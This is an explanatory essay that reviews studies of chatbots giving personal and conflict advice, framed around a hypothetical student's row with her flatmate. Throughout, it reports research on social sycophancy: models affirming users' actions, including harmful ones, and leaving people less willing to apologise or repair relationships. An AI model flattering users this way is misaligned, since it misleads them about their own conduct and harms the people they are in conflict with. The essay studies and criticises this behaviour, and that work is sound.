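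Experiments with chatbots that prompt reappraisal have mostly measured relief. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), a feasibility study, people's stress about a situation fell by an average of 0.29 points after they used the chatbot, and they came to see stress as somewhat less harmful. Reappraisal should change how demanding a situation seems or how well equipped a person feels to handle it. Neither changed significantly, so something other than reappraisal may have caused the relief.

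Laban and colleagues aimed for lasting change by having 21 students talk to a child-sized robot that ran GPT-3.5. Each student had five sessions of about 17 minutes over two weeks. The robot first asked about good things in some area of the student's life, such as relationships, and then about a difficulty. It used the earlier answers to suggest a more positive view of the difficulty, and asked a question to make the student reflect. As the sessions went on, students said the conversations became more helpful for understanding and controlling their emotions. By the end they also reported using more reappraisal and acceptance in general. Rumination and blaming others, the two habits most relevant to Hannah, did not change.

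Because there was no control group, this design can show that students will take part and think they have improved, but not that the robot caused any improvement. Two weeks of thinking about their emotions with a notebook might do as much. Students also described their usual habits before they first met the robot and again straight after the fifth conversation. Since their mood typically rose during a session, they may have described themselves more generously the second time. The ratings of understanding and control are about the conversations with the robot, so they don't measure how well students do without it.

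A stronger study would randomly assign people to talk to the robot, answer the same questions on paper, or do neither. Some weeks later, the researchers would mildly upset everyone without the robot present and see which group recovered fastest. They would also have to ask the participants' flatmates how the participants handle quarrels, to find out whether the skill transfers.

Better questionnaires could help with part of this. *Development and validation of the AI-assisted psychoemotional regulation scale (ERP-IA-6)* (Briones-Llamoctanta, Pacheco-Cavero and colleagues, 2026) presents a six-item scale developed with 538 Peruvian adults. The scale measures how much people think AI helps them identify, understand, reinterpret or moderate their everyday emotions. The items are consistent enough to give a single score. The developers deliberately left out dependence and attachment, which other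 questionnaires, such as the Conversational AI Dependence Scale and the AI Attachment Scale, cover. They caution that a high score is not evidence that the help works. Someone who has learned from a chatbot how to reinterpret a quarrel could get the same score as someone who can't do it without the chatbot.

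## What does one conversation about a conflict do to a person's judgment?

Once Hannah has calmed down a little, she asks the chatbot whether she was wrong to call Joe selfish. The answer could change what she does tomorrow. A reply that soothes her might still leave her with a worse idea of what she owes him.

The most detailed evidence comes from a group at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots endorse what users have done, then ran three experiments on how this endorsement affects people. Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, which is excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image.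 A chatbot can do this even while disagreeing with the user. For example, if Hannah writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it disagrees with her statement but endorses what she did.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The researchers tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 and others from Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They measured the action endorsement rate, which is the share of replies that affirm what the user did or plans to do, out of all replies that take an explicit position on it.

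This leaves out most replies from a typical model, whose rate is based on 885 of 3,027 advice questions. If Hannah asks for help wording a demand that Joe move out and the chatbot simply writes it, the reply doesn't count because it endorses her plan only implicitly. The preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), explains why such replies were excluded. Two human coders agreed on 84% of replies when they only had to tell explicit approval from explicit disapproval, but on 49% when they also had to separate implicit approval from neutrality. In the preprint's results with all replies included, almost all the models still endorsed users more than people did.

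The first dataset had general advice questions that Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered. The human answers endorsed the asker 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The second dataset had 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The last dataset had 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

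Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as AI affirming users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% looks like a gap in percentage points, because 48, 51 and 47 average to just under 49. If so, the models endorsed the asker in nearly nine out of ten advice questions where they took a clear position. If the figure were a relative increase, the rate would be under six in ten.

The Reddit result is weaker evidence of a bias in the user's favour than the advice questions are. In one clear failure, GPT-4o called a poster's intention to clean up commendable after the poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. The top comment explained that parks without bins expect visitors to take their rubbish home. Overall, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, but they had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have done so about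 half the time. The 51% therefore shows that the models often missed what the community saw, but not that they lean towards the user. When the researchers let the models reply freely, the figure rose to 56%. The human rate was 0% because the researchers had excluded every post whose author the community had cleared.

### Three experiments

The experiments had 2,405 participants, all in the United States, and the researchers preregistered them by publishing their plans in advance. In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum, including one about living arrangements and household responsibilities. They read either a reply from GPT-4o that said they were in the right or a rewritten version that said they were in the wrong. Then they wrote a message to the other person and answered questions as if the conflict were their own.

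The third experiment is closer to what Hannah is doing, because 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past. The researchers described four kinds of situation and kept only people who had experienced something very similar. In one example, someone goes to an ex's art show without telling their partner, who thinks they were being secretive. The other three involved meddling in somebody else's business, leaving someone out and making someone uncomfortable. This requirement excluded more than half of the people they recruited.

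Each remaining participant then discussed the conflict with a chatbot in a live, eight-round text chat. They could ask questions, argue or demand a verdict. Every chatbot was GPT-4o with hidden instructions. Half of the participants got one that treated their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the others got one that treated them as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how strongly they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three answers into a score for willingness to repair. At the end, they told participants that the chatbot's opinion had been assigned in advance and wasn't a judgment of them.

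The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the affirming replies than after the disapproving ones. Ratings went up to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, supposed author varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
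| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who talked to the affirming chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends than people who talked to the disapproving one. Average willingness, worked back from these percentages, was just under 5 with the disapproving chatbot and about 4.4 with the affirming one. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so after a chatbot had defended them for eight rounds, people on average still leaned slightly towards making amends.

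The effects on judgment were much larger for imagined conflicts than for real ones. Someone reading about a stranger's dilemma knows only what is in a few paragraphs, and the AI's reply is a big part of that. People who were in the conflict themselves know what was said and how the other person looked, and they have often made up their minds. The live result is therefore the better guide to Hannah's case, and it is the smallest of the three results.

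People preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. They trusted it more and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues point out that this gives companies a reason to keep their models sycophantic. The paper's title says that sycophancy promotes dependence, but the evidence for this is one rating of future use after a single chat. It is unclear whether people were drawn to the flattery or put off by the criticism.

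### Tone, authorship and the missing other person

In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, the researchers wrote each reply in two styles, one warm and casual and the other neutral and machine-like, to test whether flattery works because of a friendly tone. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The warm style did slightly narrow the gap in moral trust in the AI between the affirming and disapproving replies.

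In the other imagined-conflict experiment, AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some people that a human had written theirs. Those people thought better of the writer, especially of the writer's integrity, but the affirming replies shifted judgment just as much under either label. This matches the findings on labels and comfort. Warning people about sycophantic AI may not do much to reduce its influence either, according to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), which used a similar eight-turn conversation about a personal issue.

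The content of the replies is a more promising explanation than their style. In the live chats, the affirming chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving one did. It brought up how that person might see things in fewer than 10% of its messages, according to Cheng and colleagues' preprint. If Hannah spends eight rounds on how tired she was and how much the exam mattered, she may not think about Joe, who walked in that afternoon and got shouted at.

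This analysis was exploratory, and the difference may be a by-product of the instructions. A chatbot that has to tell Hannah she behaved badly will almost inevitably mention Joe's feelings, because they are the reason her behavior was bad. To find out whether leaving out the other person reduces repair, researchers would need to test an affirming chatbot that also asks about the other person's view. It could tell Hannah that her anger was fair and then ask how Joe's afternoon had been.

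### Affirming compared with what?

A second preregistered experiment seems to point the other way. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested 1,099 people on conflict scenarios. After a single conversation, those who had used a sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who had used a neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The researchers were testing whether harsher views of the people around them could explain why participants in their three-week study of sycophantic AI had become less satisfied with their social lives. Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee worked on both papers, so the differing results don't come from rival groups.

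The experiments differ mainly in what they compared the sycophantic chatbot with. Cheng and colleagues used a chatbot that disapproved of whatever the person had done, while Ibrahim and colleagues used one that presents several perspectives without taking sides. This neutral chatbot was hard to build because language models tend to affirm users even when not told to. The researchers had GPT-4o write a reply and then used a second pass to remove any validating language.

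Cheng and colleagues' design can't show whether affirmation made people feel more in the right or criticism made them feel less so, because it has no neutral chatbot and no group that skipped the chat. Suppose Hannah would rate her feeling of being in the right at 5 out of 7 after talking to the affirming chatbot and 4 after the disapproving one. Criticism lowered her rating if she would have said 5 without a chat, but affirmation raised it if she would have said 4. The researchers acknowledge the lack of a neutral condition and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

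The same reason complicates the result from Ibrahim and colleagues. If people take a neutral reply as approval, both of their groups felt supported to some degree, and a small difference between them would be unsurprising. The experiment may also have been too small to detect such a difference. With 1,099 people in two equal groups, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. The effect on repair in the live chats was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. If a neutral chatbot fell halfway between approval and disapproval, an effect of that size would shrink to about 0.13 standard deviations, and the experiment could easily miss it.

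The two studies also differ in that Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own conduct, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the other person's. Hannah could become certain that she was right to be furious without thinking any worse of Joe for forgetting a date. The evidence about perspective in the live chats is about what the chatbot wrote, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether users could take another person's perspective.

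The two results are compatible, but the second should lower confidence in the most alarming reading of the first. A chatbot that sides with people leaves them surer of themselves and less apologetic than one that criticises them. It's much less clear that it leaves them worse off than an even-handed chatbot or no conversation would. Much of the published effect may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. An experiment comparing affirming, neutral and disapproving chatbots with no conversation could measure how much, as long as researchers asked all participants about both their own conduct and the other person's.

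### Who was right?

For the live chats, the researchers chose situations in which either side could make a reasonable case, so nobody knew who had been in the wrong. They assigned the chatbot's verdict at random, which means some people who had behaved well must have spent eight rounds hearing that they hadn't. When those people became more willing to apologise, their judgment had hardly improved. The experiment shows that a chatbot can move people's opinion of their own conduct in either direction, which is worrying in itself, but it can't show which group ended up closer to the truth.

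The imagined conflicts do have a standard, because Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questions that standard in a July 2026 letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but argues, in a passage quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, where people are also likely to flatter one another.

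In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues write that the right baseline depends on the role an AI is playing, and that users often give one system several roles. Because people often see AI as a neutral source of information, the researchers compared the models with outsiders who had no stake in the conflict. Judgments from paid online workers led to the same conclusion as judgments from Reddit. The researchers say they don't know whether people close to the advice-seeker would differ from AI more or less than strangers do.

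Meng has a point about Hannah's alternatives. Hannah is choosing between a chatbot and her sister Ruth, who might well say that Joe deserved it. The 49% figure compares chatbots with strangers on the internet, some of whom enjoy criticizing people, so it doesn't show that chatbots are more partial than friends. The objection applies mainly to the audit, though, because the experiments compared one kind of reply with another.

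The same flattery might also do more harm coming from a chatbot, because people may think a chatbot is objective. Hannah can discount what Ruth says because she knows Ruth is on her side. In the live chats, some participants described a chatbot that had been instructed to agree with them as fair or unbiased. In the experiment that varied the supposed author, affirming replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. But people may call advice objective because it has convinced them, so this finding doesn't establish that perceived objectivity makes flattery more persuasive.

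Meng's letter also raises the concern that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathic and be less pleasant to use. The experiment on tone is mildly encouraging, because telling people kindly that they were wrong changed their minds about as much as telling them coldly. A chatbot therefore shouldn't need to be harsh to disagree.

### From a rating to an apology

None of these experiments studied an actual conversation between a participant and the person they had fallen out with. Cheng and colleagues may not even have measured intentions, because they asked whether people thought they *should* apologise, and plenty of people who think that never do. If behaviour changed only a little over half as much as intentions, as in Webb and Sheeran's research, the live chat's effect on real repair would be about 0.14 standard deviations, which is small for one person but could still matter across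 millions of conversations.

The messages people wrote are closer to behaviour than their answers on a rating scale. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones. But the other person didn't exist, so apologising had no consequences. According to the preprint, the instructions also asked people to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which encouraged them to repeat the verdict they had just read.

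The conflicts were fairly mild, partly to avoid distressing people. Cheng and colleagues think that real harm could be much worse, since the models in the audit also endorsed seriously harmful acts. But the effect on judgment could equally be smaller in a serious conflict, because people who have been angry with a parent for ten years are unlikely to change their minds in eight messages. In all four kinds of situation, the participant had done something that upset somebody else, so the live study is mainly about people in Joe's position. Hannah has an insult to apologise for, but she also has a real complaint, and a chatbot that persuaded her to drop it would not be helping her.

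The audit dates from March to August 2025, and companies have released newer models since, so its percentages describe those 11 models and not whichever one Hannah uses. The experiments' findings should stay relevant for longer, because they tested how people react when a chatbot affirms them, and people will probably react in much the same way whichever model does it. The experiments don't show how often current chatbots affirm people, though Ibrahim and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of real conversations in which sycophancy was most common in relationship advice. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who studies the social effects of AI, has found that sycophancy gets worse the longer people interact with a model, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. If so, an eight-round chat may show less sycophancy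 than a longer conversation would.

### The case for friction

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks the larger risk is to what people learn. She wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), the commentary that *Science* published alongside the study, and explained her view to Scientific American. Advice from real people often brings friction, by which she means the discomfort of finding that someone disagrees or disapproves. People learn from this friction how their behaviour affects others and what others will hold them accountable for. If chatbot feedback leaves it out, Perry argues, people will gradually know less about how to get along with each other. Cheng has a similar worry, and told Stanford University (2026) that people might lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations.

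This claim is about months or years, but the experiments lasted minutes. They show that a chatbot's verdict affects how willing someone is to apologise for one particular act, but not that anyone became worse at apologising or would handle the next quarrel differently. The argument also depends on people now getting useful pushback from those around them, and friends who automatically take their side don't provide much.

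The experiments support one part of Perry's argument but also complicate it. People who used the disapproving chatbot felt less in the right and more inclined to make amends, so friction can apparently come from a machine. But they also trusted that chatbot less and were less keen to use it again, and outside an experiment they could have closed the window after the second message. Hannah can't avoid Joe that easily, because he will be in the kitchen in the morning and may see what she called him differently.

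## What happens to relationships after weeks of chatbot use?

Suppose the chatbot calms Hannah down that night, and she keeps using it for the rest of the term. She tells it about Joe, a friend who keeps cancelling and her mother, and she rings Ruth less often. Perry's concern about lost friction is about habits like this. Several trials have followed people who used chatbots for five days to five weeks. The researchers mostly asked how lonely people felt, how satisfied they were with their social lives and whom they would go to for advice. They paid very little attention to how people handled disagreements.

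Much of the evidence about personal advice comes from Ibrahim and colleagues. They tested whether flattery makes people blame others as a side check in a larger project. The main project had five studies with 3,075 participants, run between January and April 2026. All the chatbots were versions of GPT-4o. Most of the studies compared the same sycophantic and neutral versions as the blame test, and two added a challenging version that questioned the user's views.

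### How an agreeable chatbot can compete with a friend

The researchers first had 228 adults describe a situation they wanted advice on, then rate how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. People rated emotional support (understanding and care) 0.77 standard deviations more important from a person than from an AI, and esteem support (validation and recognition of one's strengths) 0.64 standard deviations more important. Ratings for practical advice did not detectably differ.

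Another 391 people then discussed a situation of their own with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one rated it higher on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and esteem support (0.73), which people say they would rather get from a friend. They also felt more certain about what to do afterward, but they didn't find the information any better.

This could affect whether Hannah rings Ruth afterwards. In the next experiment, 592 people named the person they would normally consult, talked to one of the two chatbots, and then imagined raising the same problem with that person. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make the person understand (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). Both effects were a little larger when the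 confidant was a friend or relative than in the full sample, which also included people who had named a romantic partner.

These shifts in expectation are small, and the researchers did not check who went on to have the conversation. Feeling that one has talked enough isn't always bad. If Hannah and Ruth have already discussed Joe's behaviour on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, both might benefit from skipping Friday. Skipping the first evening's conversation would be a loss, because Ruth could have asked then whether Joe knew about the exam.

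### Three weeks of agreement

To see whether such shifts build up, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample of American adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, choosing from 16 topics. The researchers wrote these topics around possibly unwise acts, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, where a chatbot that simply agrees can do some damage.

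People who used the sycophantic chatbot still slightly preferred to take their problems to friends and family rather than to the chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group (d = 0.19, about a fifth of a standard deviation). They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

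Time spent with people is a crude measure, because Hannah could have dinner with Ruth every Sunday and never mention Joe, and a survey of hours would show no change. The satisfaction result is also modest, since both groups were well above the middle of the scale and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard people judge their friends by. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the analysis is weaker than it looks because the gap includes people's ratings of how well others understand them, which is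 close to asking whether they are satisfied with their social lives. Anyone who had a bad fortnight with friends would probably score low on both. How understood people felt by the chatbot did not, on its own, explain the difference in satisfaction.

Hannah, though, is choosing between using a chatbot and not using one, and the trial provides almost no evidence on that comparison. The people assigned to no AI took only the first and last surveys, and the researchers collected the preference and satisfaction ratings in between. The main paper doesn't compare any outcomes with those of the no-AI group. The 0.19-point difference could therefore mean that flattery made people's social lives less satisfying, or that the neutral chatbot made them more satisfying, perhaps by getting people to consider a friend's side before seeing that friend. If the neutral chatbot explains the difference, three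 weeks of flattery might be no worse than three weeks without a chatbot.

A shorter trial also suggests that regular AI advice affects whom people feel comfortable asking for help. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. One version of the chatbot had no information about the user, one had access to earlier sessions, and one had a profile based on a long questionnaire. The researchers report that people who used either version without a profile became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, while those who used the version with a profile stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts.

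The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend. This is a guess, and only the result for experts remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing many outcomes. Their main analysis compares comfort with friends to comfort with chatbots after the study, so part of the gap could come from people growing more comfortable with the chatbot. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't rule out that five days of thinking about difficult relationships would make people warier of asking for help even without one.

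### Why people might keep choosing flattery

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues left it unclear whether people are drawn to flattery or just put off by criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in their last study. They had 500 people chat briefly with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, without labels and in random order, and choose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. Dislike of criticism can't fully explain this, because people who disliked it could have picked the neutral version.

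People who chose the sycophantic version tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to call its advice objective. Still, 45% of participants chose something other than the sycophantic version after only three exchanges with each, so this preference apparently doesn't take weeks of use to form.

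### What happened when people gave up AI

The best comparison between using AI and not using it comes from an experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About half were randomly assigned to go without AI assistants for 14 days, and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent on other devices.

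Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more among people who gave up AI for two weeks than in the comparison group. This small effect would move someone from the middle of the loneliness ranking to about the 46th percentile. The people who gave up AI also reported more social support and met more people in person. In daily reports, they interacted with more people than the comparison group did, and this difference widened over the two weeks. The average increase in time spent socialising was not statistically reliable, though the gap between the groups grew significantly from day to day. Mood and general well-being did not change detectably.

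Two weeks after the experiment ended, about 440 people answered another survey. Those who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely than the comparison group (by 0.16 standard deviations) and said they were using AI less. But among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use was too small to be reliable. If their use had mostly returned to normal, some other change must have lasted, such as a renewed habit of calling people.

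The design has some weaknesses. Participants knew whether they were giving up AI for one day or two weeks, and those who made the effort for two weeks may have wanted to believe it helped. The two-week group also earned $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, and the extra money could have paid for more socializing. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). The researchers reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar results, but reweighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure.

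The two-week group may also have turned to other people partly because they were stuck without the chatbot, so the result doesn't show that people who never had one are less lonely. Even so, this is the only one of the longer trials to show a difference in how many people participants reported meeting.

### Small questions and the contact that comes with them

Few of these people used ChatGPT to talk about their feelings. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection came up in only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. If giving up AI made them less lonely, the end of an emotional dependence on a chatbot is unlikely to be the main reason.

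Zhao and colleagues propose that AI replaces contact with people in two ways. Users can ask AI instead of a person, such as a relative who knows a recipe or a colleague who is good at brainstorming. AI can also take over tasks that used to involve some contact with people, even if that wasn't their purpose. On the other hand, AI might save people time to spend with friends, but the experiment gives little support to this idea, because people who lost their AI assistants did not report working longer hours.

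Nearly 8% of the comments the two-week group made afterwards described turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. In 19% of comments, people described seeking more interaction in general, for example by staying longer in a conversation. About 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, so AI may displace human contact a good deal for some users and not at all for others.

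People who had had their ChatGPT accounts longer benefited more from stopping, but those who used it most each day didn't benefit most. This suggests that lost time with friends isn't the main problem, since the heaviest daily users would then have gained the most. Perhaps long-standing users no longer think to take their questions to other people, even if they use the chatbot only briefly each day. The researchers similarly suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time.

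This matters for quarrels because small requests are often how people start speaking again. Say the chain comes off Hannah's bike two days after the row, and Joe is the one in the flat who can fix bikes. Asking him would be awkward, but it would get them into the same room with something to talk about other than the exam. If a chatbot explains the repair in a minute, she can go on avoiding him. Fewer small requests could slow reconciliation in this way, but nobody has tested whether they do.

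### Trials that found little change

Earlier trials, which assigned people to talk to a chatbot every day, have mostly produced small or uncertain effects. The largest trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

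On average, participants ended up slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that either change could have come from the season or from holidays, since the trial had no group without a chatbot. The random assignment does allow comparisons between kinds of use. At a given amount of use, people assigned personal topics, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, ended up very slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics. But they were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, although one might expect heart-to-heart conversations to increase dependence.

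The trial is better known for finding that heavy users were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk, and those having a lonely month may have talked for longer. The analysis adjusts for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened during the four weeks.

In this trial, more frequent encouragement to socialise didn't seem to make much difference to how much people socialised. Automated classifiers detected reminders of the value of human connection in 23% of messages from the text version of ChatGPT and suggestions of social activities in about 15%, both higher rates than for the voice versions. People assigned to text still did not socialise more than those assigned to voice, though such advice may work for some people.

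In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, in social health (a broad measure of satisfaction with relationships and everyday life), or in how much they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

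With 155 people completing it, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. That is more than twice the effect on satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, and over four times the effect on loneliness of two weeks without AI. So the trial is decent evidence that three weeks of Replika doesn't transform an ordinary person's social life, but it can't rule out effects as small as those found in the bigger experiments.

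The one difference between the groups was that Replika users scored higher on a measure of desire to connect after one and two weeks, though not after three. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect with other people. Participants were asked whether they wanted or needed support, company or someone to talk to "right now", and a person could answer yes because the chatbot had made them more sociable or because it had left them wanting real company.

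Users who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but their social health scores were no different from other users'. People who like a chatbot may give it more credit than it deserves, as Zech and Rimé's participants gave too much credit to talking about their feelings.

The results in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) seem more encouraging. The researchers asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks about personal matters, including struggles in close relationships. By the end, 67% scored higher on interpersonal orientation, a measure of how much someone likes spending time with others and how socially anxious they are. Some participants thought the advice had helped them, including one who said that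 AI had taught them to get along better and "not cause conflict".

The 67% is much less impressive next to the comparison group, 60 people who used AI and the internet as usual. Active users' scores rose by 5.4% on average and the comparison group's by 2.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.126). Even if scores had changed at random, close to half of the active users would have improved. People can also like company and still be bad at handling conflict.

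Chandra and colleagues also quote a participant whose experience resembles Hannah's. After a very bad fight with their partner, the participant cried while talking to ChatGPT, opened up more than before, and thought they might have spiralled without it. Later they cried about having to say goodbye to it. The account leaves out what happened with the partner.

### Acting on the advice

Chatbot advice about a relationship does little good or harm unless people follow it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 2,302 people in Britain, run mostly by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they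 had followed the advice. Among those who had talked about relationships, the figure was about 70%.

These figures probably exaggerate the chatbot's influence. In the hobby group, 60% also said they had followed its advice, which shows how easily people say yes to this question. Some people may also have already planned to do what the chatbot suggested, such as ringing their brother. Still, people reported following advice on serious matters too, including 62% of those who had rated their problem as very severe. These reports are closer to a measure of behaviour than the ratings of intentions in most single-conversation experiments.

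Following the advice did not make people happier. Discussing a problem temporarily lowered well-being, and at the follow-up there was no detectable difference between those who had received advice and those who had chatted about hobbies. The control group had also talked to AI, so the experiment can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It also measured well-being in general, so a person could have made up with a sister and still scored the same because of a bad week at work.

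In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, the sycophantic chatbot gave less prosocial and more user-focused advice than the other versions did, and people reported stronger intentions to act on it. Together with the findings of Luettgau and colleagues, this makes it plausible that sycophantic chatbots lead some people to treat others worse. But no study has followed bad advice from a chatbot through to a real argument.

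### Why the results differ

Differences in what researchers compared explain much of the apparent disagreement among the trials about whether AI harms people's social lives.

| Study | What people did | Compared with | Social or well-being result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks of advice from a sycophantic chatbot | A neutral chatbot | Less satisfied with social interactions, same time with others |
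| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days of relationship advice | Other versions of the chatbot | Less comfortable asking people for advice in two of three groups |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI assistants | One day without | Less lonely, met more people |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks of daily ChatGPT use | Other voices and topics | Heavier users lonelier and less social |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Three weeks of Replika | Word games | No detectable difference in loneliness or social health |
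| Chandra and colleagues | Five weeks of emotional use | Usual use of AI | No detectable difference in liking for company |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One 20-minute advice session | A chat about hobbies | No lasting difference in well-being |

Time spent with other people didn't differ between groups in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, while people who gave up AI in the deactivation experiment reported more contact. But the three-week trial compared two chatbots that took up equal time, and both groups could still ask other AI systems about recipes and work. If everyday use of AI displaces contact, it would have displaced about as much in each group. The same is true of the Replika trial, where both activities took ten minutes a day and nobody had to stop using ChatGPT for other things. Only the deactivation experiment blocked all AI use.

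The kind of use also differs. Talking to a companion like Replika, discussing a strained friendship and asking for help with a spreadsheet could affect relationships differently. The experiments on personal advice are the most relevant to what Hannah says to the chatbot about Joe, while the deactivation experiment is more relevant to the other twenty questions she asks it that day.

Most of these trials assigned chatbot use to people who hadn't chosen it. Four weeks after the Replika trial ended, only 22% of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up said they had continued, compared with 62% of the word-game players. People who seek out a companion chatbot may react quite differently from people whom researchers pay to use one. The deactivation experiment had the advantage of studying established users, but it included only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it missed anyone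 who relied on AI too heavily to accept that offer.

Most of the evidence also comes from old models. The studies by Ibrahim, Fang and Luettgau all used GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024, and Chandra and colleagues collected their data that summer. Only the deactivation experiment involved the AI products of mid-2026, which its participants gave up. Ibrahim and colleagues expect the effects on relationships to grow as chatbots remember more about their users. The first evidence is mixed. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, but they felt no closer to one that remembered them than to one that didn't.

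### Did anyone get better or worse at conflict?

None of these studies, including the two with the most worrying results, tested how people handle a disagreement. Someone who is less satisfied with friends, or meets fewer of them, may still be able to apologise.

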